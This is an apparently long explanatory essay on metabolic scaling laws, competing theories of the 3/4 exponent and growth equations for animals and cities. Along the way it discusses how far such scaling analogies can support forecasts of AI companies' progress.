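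Glazier is not a neutral judge, having compared the reactions of those who defend the 3/4 exponent to the stages of grief. Its defenders can reasonably reply that exponents could have averaged anything, yet in several large datasets they average close to 3/4. Glazier suggests that this average could be a side effect of upper and lower limits on the exponent, with evolution free to vary it between them. Limits of 0.5 and 1 would fit, since their midpoint is 0.75, but Glazier also proposes limits of 2/3 and 1, whose midpoint is 0.83. The near-constant energy use per gram from bacteria to whales also needs explaining, but a universal exponent of 3/4 can't explain it, because it predicts that energy use per gram falls steeply as body size increases.

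### Activity, organs and sleep

The exponent can depend on what an animal is doing. With Clarke's exponents, a reptile species ten times heavier than another uses 5.8 times as much energy at rest but 7.8 times as much in daily life. In birds, the exponent is nearly the same at rest and in daily life. Glazier reports that the exponent approaches 1 both in animals exerting themselves to the maximum and in torpid ones, whose metabolism has slowed far below its resting level.

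Energy use also scales differently across an animal's organs. Wang, O'Connor and colleagues (2001) estimated in *The reconstruction of Kleiber's law at the organ-tissue level* that in mammals the energy use of the liver and brain rises with body mass to a power of about 0.6, and that of the heart to a power of about 0.86. The organs' combined energy use gave an exponent close to Kleiber's. However, a sum of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. As body size increases, the parts with higher exponents make up a growing share of the total, so the slope of the total gradually rises.

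Sleep may bias even careful measurements of metabolic rate. Norman, Cortese and colleagues (2026) argue in *The myth of the metabolic baseline* that an animal has no constant resting rate, because it does different maintenance work when awake and asleep. For instance, it builds and repairs proteins mostly during sleep and controls its temperature mostly when awake. They estimate that animals use about 44% of their maintenance energy while awake. Many of the figures are inferred indirectly from humans and other mammals, so the paper is better evidence that a bias exists than of its size.

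The effect of sleep on a measured exponent would depend on the range of masses in the sample. Suppose that differences in sleep made the metabolic rates of the largest animals 20% too high relative to the smallest, with the error growing steadily in between. This would raise the exponent by only 0.014 in the collection of 626 mammals that Savage and colleagues used, which spans 5.5 orders of magnitude in mass. Within a species whose members differ tenfold in mass, it would raise the exponent by 0.08, nearly the difference between 2/3 and 3/4. Sleep is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between broad groups, but it could explain some of the variation within species.

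### Three readings of the variation

Some biologists interpret this variation in the exponent as noise around a universal law, others as evidence of a family of laws that each hold under certain conditions, and still others as a result of natural selection that could have turned out differently. These interpretations lead to different predictions about, for example, a newly discovered animal that weighs 100 times as much as a well-studied relative.

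Under a universal 3/4 law, an organism 100 times heavier than another should use about 32 times as much energy, and knowing how it lives would not improve the estimate of the exponent. Hatton (2019), in *Linking scaling laws*, notes that similar scaling within and across groups would be consistent with a single underlying process. The averages near 3/4 are consistent with such a process, but the exponent of 0.95 across all of life is not.

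If the scaling law differs among groups of animals, a forecaster must first know which group an animal belongs to. For animals with a circulatory system, Clarke's usual range of exponents, 0.6 to 0.8, means that a hundredfold increase in mass requires 16 to 40 times the energy. For jellyfish and comb jellies, the same increase would require about 70 to 90 times the energy. Both ranges are wide, but they don't overlap, and the gap between them reflects a difference in anatomy.

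If selection sets the exponent, the forecaster also needs to know the animal's surroundings. Glazier describes populations of a small freshwater crustacean in isolated springs, some with predatory fish and some without. Metabolic rate, growth rate and gill area all have lower exponents in the populations with fish. A forecaster who knew which springs had fish could predict which populations would have lower exponents, but not the values of those exponents.

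A family of laws fits the differences between broad groups best, and selection probably accounts for part of the variation within each group. But nobody knows all the conditions that determine which law applies. Isaac and Carbone found that neither metabolic theory nor its competitors could explain why orders differ, so a biologist would have to measure the exponent for an animal from an unstudied order.

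### Comparisons between species and growth within one

Most of these exponents compare adults of different species, so they need not describe what happens to one animal as it grows. A little algebra shows why. Suppose that within each species metabolic rate B follows

log B = a + w·log M

where M is an individual's mass, w is the slope within the species, and a is a level that can differ from species to species. If a changes with the average mass of the species, M̄, so that a = a₀ + c·log M̄, then a line drawn through the species averages has a slope of w + c. It matches the slope within a species only if c is zero. The chart by Hoehler and colleagues shows the same effect among larger groups. The line through all of life is steeper than the lines for mammals, birds, fish or insects because those lines sit at different heights.

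Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate*, tested whether the exponent is the same within species as between them, using 3,767 measurements on 174 cold-blooded species. The average exponent was 0.760 within species and 0.768 between them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The agreement was weaker in some groups. The average within species was 0.816 for fish and 0.722 for earthworms and their relatives.

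Temperature had a stronger effect on metabolic rate within a species than between species in 172 of the 174 cases. By Wang and Zhao's estimates, warming a typical species from 15°C to 25°C multiplies its metabolic rate by about 2.3, while comparing different species at those temperatures gives a factor of only 1.7. Wang and Zhao attribute the gap to adaptation, since species from cold places have evolved ways to keep their metabolism up. A comparison between species includes that adaptation, while an individual animal that suddenly gets warmer has had no time to adapt.

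Even when the exponents agree, the causes may differ. One species of planarian flatworm grows when it eats and shrinks when it starves, over about a thousandfold range of mass. Ilker and colleagues report that its exponent is very close to 3/4, apparently because larger worms store more reserves in each cell while the energy use per cell stays about the same. The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar, grows less regularly, increasing its mass about ten-thousandfold through five stages separated by moults. Each stage seems to have its own slope, and metabolic rate can jump at a moult while mass stays the same, though another analysis fits all of its growth with a single exponent of about 0.9. The slope within a species can also be above 1. *Intraspecific scaling of home range size and its bioenergetic association* (2025) gives exponents of 1.10 for resting metabolism and 1.19 for the energy spent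 on exercise.

Comparing AI companies of different sizes at one date raises the same difficulty. Companies with more computing power also differ in their staff, data and methods, so a line through them has a slope of w + c. To forecast what one company would gain from ten times as much computing power, we need w alone. The comparison could understate or overstate w, just as comparing species understates the effect of warming and the line through all of life overstates how steeply metabolism rises among mammals. Following one company over time would help if its staff, data and methods changed little or the forecaster could account for the changes. Even then, the forecaster might not be able to predict a jump like the caterpillar's from past growth.

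## Theories of why metabolism scales as it does

A forecaster who knew what causes metabolic scaling could work out which animals a scaling law should cover and where it should fail. Biologists and physicists have proposed many explanations since the heat-loss argument of 1838. The most influential is the 1997 network theory of West, Brown and Enquist.

### From branching blood vessels to 3/4

Ilker and colleagues estimate that oxygen can diffuse only about a quarter of a millimetre into living tissue before the cells use it up. Most larger animals therefore need a circulatory system, which the 1997 theory models as a tree running from the aorta, the main artery, to the capillaries, the smallest vessels. Savage, Deeds and Fontana listed the theory's eight assumptions in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory* (2008), having found no complete list elsewhere.

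| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| The supply network determines how metabolism scales | A reason to look for the exponent in the blood vessels |
| Vessels form a sequence of levels from aorta to capillaries | A way to count branchings |
| All vessels at one level are identical | One length and one radius for each level |
| Every vessel splits into the same number of branches | The number of capillaries |
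| The network reaches all living tissue | The ratio of vessel lengths between levels |
| Natural selection has minimised the energy lost in pumping | The ratio of vessel radii, and a blood volume proportional to body mass |
| Capillaries have the same size and flow in every species | A fixed energy supply per capillary |
| Blood exchanges oxygen and nutrients only in the capillaries | The link between blood flow and metabolic rate |

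Several of these are rough approximations. For example, blood passes through fewer levels on its way to the heart's own muscle than on its way to the foot.

Suppose each vessel splits into n branches. Each vessel supplies a region of tissue about as wide as the vessel is long, so the region's volume is proportional to the length cubed. At each level of branching, the regions together must make up the whole body. Each branch therefore supplies 1/n of its parent's region and is n^(−1/3) times as long as its parent.

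The radii depend on how the vessels lose energy. In large arteries each heartbeat travels as a pressure wave, and part of the wave reflects wherever the total cross-section changes. To prevent this, the branches must have the same total cross-section as their parent, so each radius is n^(−1/2) times the parent's. In small vessels friction matters more, and the ratio that takes the least energy is n^(−1/3), which is known as Murray's law. The total cross-section then grows at each branching, so the blood slows down.

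The exponent of 3/4 comes from the large vessels. One level closer to the heart there are n times fewer vessels, but each has n times the cross-section and n^(1/3) times the length. That level therefore holds n^(1/3) times as much blood, or 26% more if vessels split in two. If this pattern held all the way down to the capillaries, the aorta alone would hold C^(4/3) times as much blood as one capillary, where C is the number of capillaries. Most of the blood would be in the largest vessels, so the total volume V would grow in the same way:

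V ∝ C^(4/3)

Metabolic rate B is proportional to the number of capillaries C, because every capillary delivers the same amount, and body mass M is proportional to blood volume V. V ∝ C^(4/3), so M ∝ B^(4/3) and B ∝ M^(3/4). An animal with 8 times as many capillaries has 16 times the blood and mass, but uses only 8 times the energy.

### Objections to the mathematics and the biology

Kozłowski and Konarzewski (2004), in *Is West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling mathematically correct*, argued that the model's derivation contradicts itself. It divides the body into spheres, each with a diameter equal to the length of the vessel it surrounds. If capillaries have the same length in every species, the spheres around them have the same volume, so an animal twice as heavy needs twice as many capillaries, and the exponent is 1. In their numerical example, blood fills 6% of a body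 weighing about 1 milligram but 53% of one weighing 690 milligrams.

Brown, West and Enquist replied in *Yes, West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling* (2005) that only the capillary has a fixed size, while the volume of tissue it supplies grows as M^(1/4). They reworked the example to keep blood volume proportional to mass and recovered the 3/4 exponent. Kozłowski and Konarzewski objected in *West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling again* (2005) that this calculation assumes what it should prove and does not check that the tissue around the capillaries adds up to the whole body.

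A small change makes the algebra consistent. Within one animal, the volume a vessel supplies must be proportional to its length cubed, but the constant of proportionality can differ between animals. Vessel length then increases less than body length as animals get larger. In an animal 10,000 times heavier, the aorta would be 10 times as long, while a body of unchanged shape would be about 22 times as long. The theory therefore avoids contradiction only if "reaching all living tissue" means something looser than the picture of spheres implies.

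Another critic, Chaui-Berlinck, called the energy calculation "mathematically incorrect and ill-posed", but *Comment on A critical understanding of the fractal* attributed that conclusion to "rudimentary mathematical mistakes". A related theory derives the 3/4 exponent from the fractal geometry of the surface through which capillaries release nutrients. In *The fractal geometry of nutrient exchange surfaces does not provide an explanation*, Painter (2005) corrected perceived errors in this derivation and obtained an exponent of 1.

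The biological objection is harder to answer. Kozłowski and Konarzewski noted that warm-blooded animals usually run at four or five times their basal metabolic rate, and that flying insects reach 15 to 100 times their resting rate. A network that can deliver this much does not limit metabolism at rest. Supply also adjusts to demand. For example, exercise training increases capillary density by about 20%.

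Brown and colleagues answered that the same principles should apply during activity, though the model would probably need changes because the heart speeds up and blood moves to the muscles. They also pointed to mammals' energy use in the wild, which scales with an exponent close to 3/4. This reply does not clearly connect the basal rate, which the theory became famous for explaining, to the limits of the network. If the network instead limits the maximum rate, the theory should predict the exponent during hard exercise, which is well above 3/4.

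### Corrections for animals of finite size

The derivation of 3/4 ignores the blood in small vessels, where every level holds the same amount. Including it gives

M = a·B^(4/3) + b·B

where a and b are constants. The first term dominates completely only in an infinitely large animal. In smaller ones the second term pulls the exponent towards 1, and where the two terms are equal the slope on logarithmic axes is 6/7, or about 0.86.

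This correction is large for real mammals. With the values used in 1997, the small-vessel pattern covers the 24 levels nearest the capillaries, and a shrew has only 25 levels in total and a human about 34. Savage and colleagues generated artificial animals that obeyed the theory and spanned eight orders of magnitude in mass, roughly from a shrew to a whale. A straight line fitted to them had a slope of 0.81, which is outside the confidence intervals of the published exponents they considered for mammals' basal metabolic rate.

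The theory also predicts that the slope falls towards 3/4 as animals get larger, but in measured mammals it rises. Kozłowski and Konarzewski had already found a slope of 0.66 for mammals under a kilogram, where the theory predicts the steepest scaling.

Savage and colleagues tried several changes to the model. Spreading the transition from large-vessel to small-vessel branching over many levels made little difference. Letting vessels split into more branches near the capillaries lowered the exponent, but never to 3/4. If all vessels followed the large-vessel pattern, the curve would bend in the right direction, with a fitted slope of about 0.74, but blood would flow as fast in the capillaries as in the aorta, which it does not. Savage and colleagues kept the premise that supply networks explain the scaling, though their results give it no independent support, and concluded that at least one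 assumption about the network's structure or flow must change.

### Marchesi's branching formula

Marchesi (2026), in *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem*, offers a formula that covers both kinds of branching. It is one author's proposal, in a preprint from April. It describes each branching by an exponent x, chosen so that the parent's radius to the power x equals the sum of the branches' radii to the power x. If x is 2, the total cross-section stays the same, and if x is 3, the vessels follow Murray's law. In three dimensions the metabolic exponent is

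3x/(6 + x)

The formula follows from the same steps as before. The square of the aorta's radius grows as C^(2/x) and its length as C^(1/3), so blood volume and body mass grow as C^(2/x + 1/3). The metabolic exponent is therefore 1/(2/x + 1/3), which equals 3/4 when x is 2, about 0.88 when x is 2.5, and 1 when x is 3.

Marchesi argues that the 1997 derivation fails under its own assumptions because it takes x to be 3. Every level then holds the same volume of blood, the aorta no longer dominates, and metabolism is almost proportional to mass. This is correct for a network in which x is 3 throughout. But Savage and colleagues and Ilker and colleagues both present the theory with x equal to 2 in the large vessels and 3 only in the small ones, so the objection does not apply. Marchesi's own explanation of the 3/4 exponent, based on pressure waves in the large arteries, is also close to the one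 it is meant to replace.

Some evidence also conflicts with the new formula. An x of 2 requires pressure waves to travel at the same speed in wide and narrow vessels. Marchesi calculates an x of 2.5 using a standard formula for elastic arteries, in which the speed depends on the radius. The measured average in pigs' coronary arteries is about 2.7. Marchesi expects values near 2 only in the largest arteries and acknowledges that few measurements could test this.

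In very small mammals, friction should damp the pressure waves and raise the metabolic exponent to about 0.9. The preprint's figures put this change at a body mass of about 9 grams. This again contradicts the shallow slope found in small mammals. The preprint also predicts an exponent near 2/3 for flatworms, but the exponent for planarians, the best-studied case, is very close to 3/4. It states that the exponent falls if blood volume grows faster than body mass, but its equations imply that the exponent rises.

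### Other routes to a sublinear exponent

Heat loss requires no assumptions about a network. A resting animal must lose heat as fast as it produces it, so

B = h·A·ΔT

where A is its surface area, ΔT is the difference in temperature between its skin and its surroundings, and h measures how easily heat escapes. If h and ΔT were the same for all animals in the coldest surroundings they can tolerate without producing extra heat, B would follow surface area and the exponent would be 2/3. But Ilker and colleagues report that this ΔT grows roughly as M^0.2. A polar bear can rest at −30°C without using extra energy. If better insulation made h fall as M^(−0.12), the exponent would be 2/3 + 0.2 − 0.12, or about 0.75. Heat loss is therefore compatible with either of the disputed fractions. It cannot explain sublinear scaling in cold-blooded animals, which do not heat themselves to a constant temperature.

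In 1999 the physicists Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo derived the 3/4 exponent without fractals or pressure waves. Their model is a body of width L, full of sites that each use energy at a fixed rate and receive blood from the centre by the most direct routes. The number of sites, and so the metabolic rate, grows as L³. The amount of blood on its way to each site grows with the site's distance from the centre, so the total volume of blood grows as L³ × L = L⁴. If blood volume is proportional to mass, metabolic rate grows as M^(3/4). The argument is less general than it looks because, as Ilker and colleagues point out, it implicitly assumes that blood takes the same time to cross every link in the network.

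An older theory, proposed by Thomas McMahon in 1973, derives the 3/4 exponent from the need for bodies to resist buckling. A column's radius must grow as M^(3/8) to keep it from buckling under its own weight, so its cross-sectional area grows as M^(3/4). If muscles scale the same way, so does their power, which is proportional to their cross-sectional area. However, muscles contribute little to metabolism at rest, and many organisms have none.

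Other theories treat metabolic rate as a sum of costs. One version adds a cost proportional to mass to another proportional to surface area:

B = c₁·M + c₂·M^(2/3)

The slope rises from 2/3 in small animals towards 1 in large ones, and passes 3/4 where the first term makes up a quarter of the total. The measured curve bends in the same direction. The usual interpretation of the first term as useful work and the second as waste heat is doubtful, because biologists measure B as the total heat an animal gives off. A more detailed version has ten processes and twenty adjustable numbers, many of them hard to measure.

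A theory of energy reserves divides the body into working tissue, which needs upkeep, and stores such as fat. Upkeep is proportional to the mass of working tissue. Animals draw on their stores through the surfaces of separate pools, and these surfaces grow more slowly than the pools' volumes, so the stores must grow as the 4/3 power of the working tissue to meet demand. Adding the two parts gives M = a·B^(4/3) + b·B, where M is body mass and B is metabolic rate. The full network theory gives the same equation with different constants, although the reserve theory contains no blood vessels. The reserve theory therefore also predicts a curve that bends the opposite way from the data.

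Craig White, who had argued for an exponent of 2/3 with Seymour in 2003, took a different approach in 2022 with Dustin Marshall and others. In their model, a young animal puts its spare energy into growth, and an adult diverts an increasing share to reproduction, while facing a constant risk of death. They looked for the metabolic exponent that maximises expected lifetime reproduction. With their preferred values for the other quantities, the best exponent was close to 3/4, and over the ranges they considered plausible it was usually below 1. In the Monash University press release *Mathematical model of animal growth* (2022), White contrasts this theory, in which animals have their metabolism "because it's the best", with theories in which they have it "because they must".

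The model depends heavily on its inputs, some of which are guesses. Kearney and Jusup (2023) showed in *Comment on Metabolic scaling is the product of life-history optimization* that it fits the growth and reproduction of some species poorly, including the domestic chicken, and warned that realistic input values might change the results substantially. In *Response to Comments on Metabolic scaling is the product of life-history optimization*, White, Alton and colleagues (2023) accepted that the model is incomplete for some species and proposed tests to distinguish optimisation from physical constraint. *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates* (Kozłowski, Konarzewski and colleagues) also attributes sublinear scaling to selection, through the effect of mortality on how animals divide their energy.

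### From a good fit to a mechanism

Because so many mechanisms can produce an exponent near 3/4, measuring that value does little to identify the cause. In their reply, Brown and colleagues suggested that if insects' metabolism scales as M^(3/4), similar network principles should apply to the tubes that carry air through their bodies. Kozłowski and Konarzewski rejected the inference because "different causes may lead to similar results". They had already pointed out that insect larvae repeat these tubes in each body segment, so a larger insect need not have a single tree with more levels of branching.

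The direction of the curve separates the theories better than the average exponent does. In mammals, the slope rises with body mass.

| Theory | Slope in small animals | Slope in large animals | Direction matches mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching network of 1997, full equation | towards 1 | 3/4 | no |
| Energy reserves | towards 1 | 3/4 | no |
| Marchesi's formula | about 0.9 | 3/4 | no |
| Direct routes from a centre | 3/4 | 3/4 | no curve |
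| Resistance to buckling | 3/4 | 3/4 | no curve |
| Heat loss with equal insulation | 2/3 | 2/3 | no curve |
| Costs proportional to mass and surface | 2/3 | towards 1 | yes |
| Optimal life history | depends on inputs | depends on inputs | no fixed prediction |

The formula that adds two uses of energy has an extra adjustable constant, so its success in this test is weak evidence that those two uses are the real ones. Measurements of mass and metabolic rate, however precise, could not distinguish the network theory from the reserve theory, because both use the same equation. Biologists would have to measure something else, such as the widths of arteries or the amount of stored fat.

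The choice of mechanism matters most outside the measured range. If an animal were 100 times heavier than the heaviest on record, the network theory predicts it would use about 32 times as much energy, while the theory that adds two kinds of energy use could predict close to 100 times as much. Knowing the right mechanism would help only if its assumptions still held at that size. A theory based on arteries, even if correct, would not apply to jellyfish, which have none. Ilker and colleagues suggest that groups of organisms may scale differently because different mechanisms are at work in them. Glazier similarly describes several mechanisms that depend on circumstances and operate within physical limits.

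### Wind tunnels and the assumptions behind an analogy

Engineers extrapolate from small models to full-sized aircraft with much more confidence. They rely on dimensional analysis, which uses the fact that physical laws cannot depend on the choice of units. At low speeds, the drag on a given shape depends on its length L, its speed v, and the density ρ and viscosity μ of the air. These four quantities combine into only one independent number without units, the Reynolds number, ρvL/μ. If a model has the same shape and Reynolds number as the aircraft, the air flows around both in the same pattern, and the drag divided by ρv²L² is the same for both.

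The method also shows when a test will fail. A one-tenth-scale model in ordinary air needs ten times the aircraft's speed to match its Reynolds number. For an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second, that is 700 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound. At that speed the air compresses strongly, and a second ratio, the Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound), no longer matches. Engineers can avoid the problem by using pressurised or very cold air.

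Blood flow has a similar ratio, the Womersley number, which compares the inertia of pulsing blood with its viscosity. Marchesi calculates a value of about 19 for the human aorta and expects it to grow as M^(1/4). That gives about 2.5 for a 20-gram mouse and about 50 for a four-tonne elephant. Pulsing blood therefore flows differently in the two animals, even if both lie near the same line on a chart of metabolic rates.

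AI development has no equivalent of the Reynolds number. A forecaster can calculate ratios such as computing power per researcher, but no known law implies that two companies with the same ratio will progress in the same way. Dimensional analysis also doesn't work on many of the relevant quantities, because they are counts or test scores and have no physical units.

Some assumptions of the metabolic theories have partial counterparts in data centres. A data centre is a physical network that delivers power and data to many processors and removes their heat. At any one time the processors may be identical, like capillaries, but each generation of chips improves on the last. Engineers also try to reduce losses, though companies will often pay for wasted energy if it saves time. The derivation of the 3/4 exponent also requires blood volume to be proportional to body mass, which has no obvious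 counterpart. Even if every assumption held, the result would relate a data centre's size to its output and would not predict how fast researchers, human or artificial, find better algorithms.

The sum of costs is a closer match for AI research, which combines tasks that may speed up at different rates. Suppose writing code and running experiments each take half of a project's time. Making coding ten times faster cuts the total time by 45%, but a second tenfold speedup cuts the remaining time by less than 10%. A power law fitted to the first speedup would overestimate the time saved by the second.

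AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers and doing research, much as animals in the life-history model divide their energy among different uses. A company can change this division in a single budget, whereas animals change theirs over many generations of selection. An exponent estimated while a company used most of its computing power to serve customers might not hold after the company moved most of that power to research.

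## Growth equations: when an exponent gives a ceiling and when it gives runaway growth

A growth equation adds time to a scaling law by relating how fast something grows to its current size. Biologists use such equations to model how young animals grow, and other researchers have applied them to cities and AI. A small change in the exponent can determine whether growth stops, continues forever or, in the equation, reaches infinity at a finite time.

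### Why slowing growth need not stop

A sublinear power law has no ceiling, and growth that follows one need not have a ceiling either. Suppose an animal took in energy in proportion to m^(3/4), where m is its mass in multiples of its birth mass, and turned all of it into new tissue:

dm/dt = a·m^(3/4)

Here dm/dt is the rate of growth and a is a constant. If a is 1 per year, the solution is m = (1 + t/4)^4, with t in years and m in multiples of birth mass. The animal would have about 1,300 times its birth mass after 20 years and 457,000 times after a century. Its percentage growth rate would fall from 100% a year at birth to 10% a year at 10,000 times its birth mass, and would keep falling but never reach zero.

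Growth reaches a ceiling only if some cost grows faster than intake. Suppose keeping existing tissue alive uses energy that could otherwise add 10% to an animal's mass each year. This upkeep is proportional to mass, while intake rises only as m^(3/4). If intake is ten times upkeep at birth, the two become equal at 10,000 times the birth mass. No energy is then left for new tissue, and growth stops.

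### The growth model of West, Brown and Enquist

Four years after their network theory, West, Brown and Enquist (2001), in *A general model for ontogenetic growth*, turned this reasoning into an equation for the growth of an individual animal. An animal's energy goes either to its existing cells or to making new ones. If each cell needs power B_c and each new cell costs energy E_c, an animal with N cells has a metabolic rate of

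B = N·B_c + E_c·dN/dt

Replacing the number of cells with mass, and B with a power law in mass, gives

dm/dt = a·m^α − c·m

Growth stops when the two terms on the right are equal, which happens at

m = (a/c)^(1/(1−α))

The energy needed to make a cell, E_c, appears in both a and c, so it cancels out of the ratio. An animal whose tissue takes more energy to make grows more slowly but does not end up smaller as an adult.

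The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent. The table below uses a = 1 and c = 0.1 per year, so intake at birth is ten times upkeep. Sizes are in multiples of birth mass.

| Exponent α | Size after 1 year | Size after 20 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.2 | 156 | 1,000 |
| 3/4 | 2.2 | 425 | 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | about 16,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 | 2.5 | about 66 million | none |

After a year the largest of these animals is only about 13% heavier than the smallest, yet one of them will stop growing at 1,000 times its birth mass and another will never stop. Early growth is therefore a very poor guide to the ceiling. So is a rough estimate of the exponent, because the disputed fractions 2/3 and 3/4 give ceilings that differ tenfold. An error in a/c also matters more when α is close to 1. Doubling a/c multiplies the ceiling by 8 if α is 2/3, but by 1,024 if α is 0.9.

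The equation is older than the network theory. Kearney's *What is the status of metabolic theory* traces it to the physiologist August Pütter, who proposed it about a century ago, though biologists usually credit Ludwig von Bertalanffy. Von Bertalanffy also considered a version in which upkeep grows as m^γ, which gives a ceiling whenever γ is larger than the intake exponent α. For example, intake proportional to mass still gives a ceiling if upkeep grows as mass squared. This is the logistic equation, which produces the familiar S-curve. If upkeep grew more slowly than intake, growth would never stop, even with both exponents below 1. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the intake exponent alone whether there is a ceiling.

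### Objections to the growth model

The main criticism of the 2001 model is about how it accounts for energy. West, Brown and Enquist took the incoming energy to be the animal's resting metabolic rate, and the energy needed to build new tissue to be the energy the tissue contains. But metabolic rate measures energy that leaves the body as heat, and Clarke points out that the same energy cannot also be stored in tissue. In a typical protein, more than 99% of the energy comes from the food molecules that make it up, and less than 1% from the metabolism that joins them together.

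Two revisions in 2008 tried to fix this. One redefined the intake as the rate at which an animal assimilates energy, which Clarke finds ambiguous, and the other amounted to a simplified form of an energy budget biologists had used for decades. Most researchers still use the original equation. Ilker and colleagues keep it too but interpret every term as heat, so the energy attributed to growth is the heat an animal gives off while building tissue. Measured this way, young vertebrates give off between 800 and 9,500 joules for each gram of new tissue. The formula for the ceiling stays the same. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that the equation follows from basic physics, but leaves open whether animals grow this way.

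The growth data seemed to support the model strongly. Animals from guppies to cows fall on the same curve when (m/M)^(1/4) is plotted against a suitably rescaled age, where m is an animal's mass and M is its adult mass. But Banavar and colleagues showed in *Scaling and universality in ontogenetic growth* that measurements of a cow, a hen and a guppy fit equally well with an exponent of 2/3. Ilker and colleagues got a similar result for 15 animals with exponents of 0.55 and 0.95. The rescaling uses each species' own adult mass. For any exponent below 1, the equation then gives the curve 1 − e^(−τ), where τ is the rescaled age, so almost any animal that grows quickly and then levels off will land near it.

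In reply, West, Enquist and Brown (2002), in *Modelling universality and scaling*, stressed that their equation comes from a mechanism, while most growth equations only describe the data. But *Should We Care If Models Are Phenomenological or Mechanistic?* (2019) describes a model with a different mechanism, in which growth slows because fish put more and more of their energy into reproduction. Its fit to the growth of several fish species was indistinguishable from that of the 2001 model. The two models would differ if conditions changed. For instance, a fish that could not reproduce should keep growing under the reproduction model, while under the 2001 model its upkeep would still stop its growth.

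Growth does not always level off either. Biologists have often described invertebrate growth with exponentials or plain power laws, according to *When growth models are not universal*. Bacteria, with an exponent near 1, grow roughly exponentially until they divide, so their size depends on when they divide and not on a balance between intake and upkeep.

Turkeys and quail are the hardest case for forecasting growth from an exponent. Ilker and colleagues report that these birds have a metabolic exponent above 1 when very young and below 1 later. A forecaster who measured only chicks and assumed a constant exponent would have predicted growth without limit. The adult birds still fall close to the universal curve, which assumes one exponent for life.

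To apply the equation to AI, a forecaster would need to identify the upkeep. Chips are a reasonable candidate, since they wear out, become obsolete and need electricity. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model has the same form: a country's stock of machines stops growing when all new investment goes to replacing old machines, and better technology raises that ceiling. Training algorithms do not wear out, so a levelling-off in the number of chips would not imply a levelling-off in the efficiency of the software that runs on them. Better algorithms may become harder to find, but that would reduce the intake term, not add an upkeep term.

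### Cities and the prediction of a singularity

With an exponent above 1, the same equation can give runaway growth instead of a ceiling. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, applied it to cities. They fitted power laws to data from cities in the United States, China and Europe, using population in place of body mass, and found three groups of exponents.

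| Quantity | Exponent | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | United States |
| Economic output | 1.15 | China |
| Economic output | 1.13 | Germany |
| Total wages | 1.12 | United States |
| Housing | 1.00 | United States |
| Road surface | 0.83 | Germany |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | United States |

By these figures, a city with twice the population has about 2.4 times as many patents but only 1.7 times as many petrol stations. Bettencourt and colleagues attributed the low exponents to shared infrastructure and the high ones to social interaction, which also spreads disease and crime.

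They then wrote a growth equation for a city with N residents:

E·dN/dt = Y₀·N^β − R·N

Y₀·N^β is the city's output, R is the upkeep of one resident, and E is the cost of adding one. If β is below 1, the city's size has a ceiling, as an animal's does. If β is 1, the city grows exponentially. If β is above 1, output grows faster than upkeep as the city grows, and a city that starts large enough reaches an infinite population at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. The expression that gave the animal's ceiling now gives a minimum size, below which a city shrinks.

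No city can have infinitely many residents, so Bettencourt and colleagues inferred that growth would end in stagnation or collapse unless a major innovation changed the conditions and restarted the equation. A larger city reaches its singularity sooner, so the time between innovations has to keep getting shorter. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* extends this idea to whole civilisations, as a possible reason we see no sign of others in the universe.

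To avoid the singularity, an innovation would have to change the constants in the growth equation, not just restart it. Once upkeep is small compared with output, the time left before the singularity is proportional to N^(1−β), so with an exponent of 1.15, a city ten times larger has 71% as much time left. If each innovation restarts the same equation after the population has grown tenfold, each interval between innovations is 29% shorter than the last, and infinitely many intervals add up to about 3.4 times the length of the first.

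Two assumptions behind the prediction are doubtful even if the exponents are right. The equation turns surplus output into additional residents, but a richer city may build larger homes or save the money instead. It also takes an exponent measured across many cities at one date and applies it to one city over time. As with animals, the exponent across cities can differ from the exponent for a single city as it grows. If productive firms choose to locate in big cities, for example, a small city would gain less by growing than the exponent across cities implies.

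### Disputes over the urban exponents

The exponents depend on how researchers fit them. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) repeated the analysis of economic output for 366 American metropolitan areas and found an exponent of 1.12, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 1.15. The fitted line accounted for 96% of the variation in total output. That is weak evidence that size makes people more productive, because a city with ten times the people will have roughly ten times the output either way. Shalizi calculated that a line with an exponent of exactly 1 would account for 94% of the variation if output per person had nothing to do with size.

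Output per person is more informative, and the power law accounts for only 24% of its variation. The power law predicts a typical city's output per person to within about 26%, compared with 30% when every city is assigned the same figure.

Shalizi also tried curves with different implications for growth. In a logarithmic curve, output per person keeps rising with city size, but more and more slowly. In a logistic curve, it levels off. Both fitted about as well as the power law. When Shalizi simulated cities from the logistic curve and fitted a power law to them, the exponent was 1.12, with a range of 1.10 to 1.15, the same as for the real cities.

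If output per person levels off, total output in very large cities becomes proportional to population, and the growth equation gives an ordinary exponential instead of a singularity. We can't tell from the American data which kind of curve is right, because the curves differ mostly at city sizes larger than any that exist. Bettencourt later defended the power law by arguing that the alternatives had no better theory behind them. That is a fair reason to prefer it as a description, but a weak reason to extend it to infinity.

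City size may also be a proxy for the mix of industries. When Shalizi controlled for the shares of four specialised industries, including finance and professional services, in the 133 cities with complete figures, the remaining effect of population on output per person was almost exactly zero. An older theory in economic geography explains why. Many towns can support a surgeon, but a professor of surgery needs to serve a much larger area, so the most specialised work gathers in a few central places. Size may still matter, since it may be what attracts the specialists. But not every city can be the centre that serves the others, so if all cities grew, they would not all gain the advantage that the largest have now.

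Another difficulty is deciding where a city ends. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways. They joined neighbouring districts above a chosen population density, then added areas from which a chosen share of people commuted. Most quantities were roughly proportional to population, and total income was so wherever they drew the boundaries. A later study, *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017), also could not reject an exponent of 1 for income.

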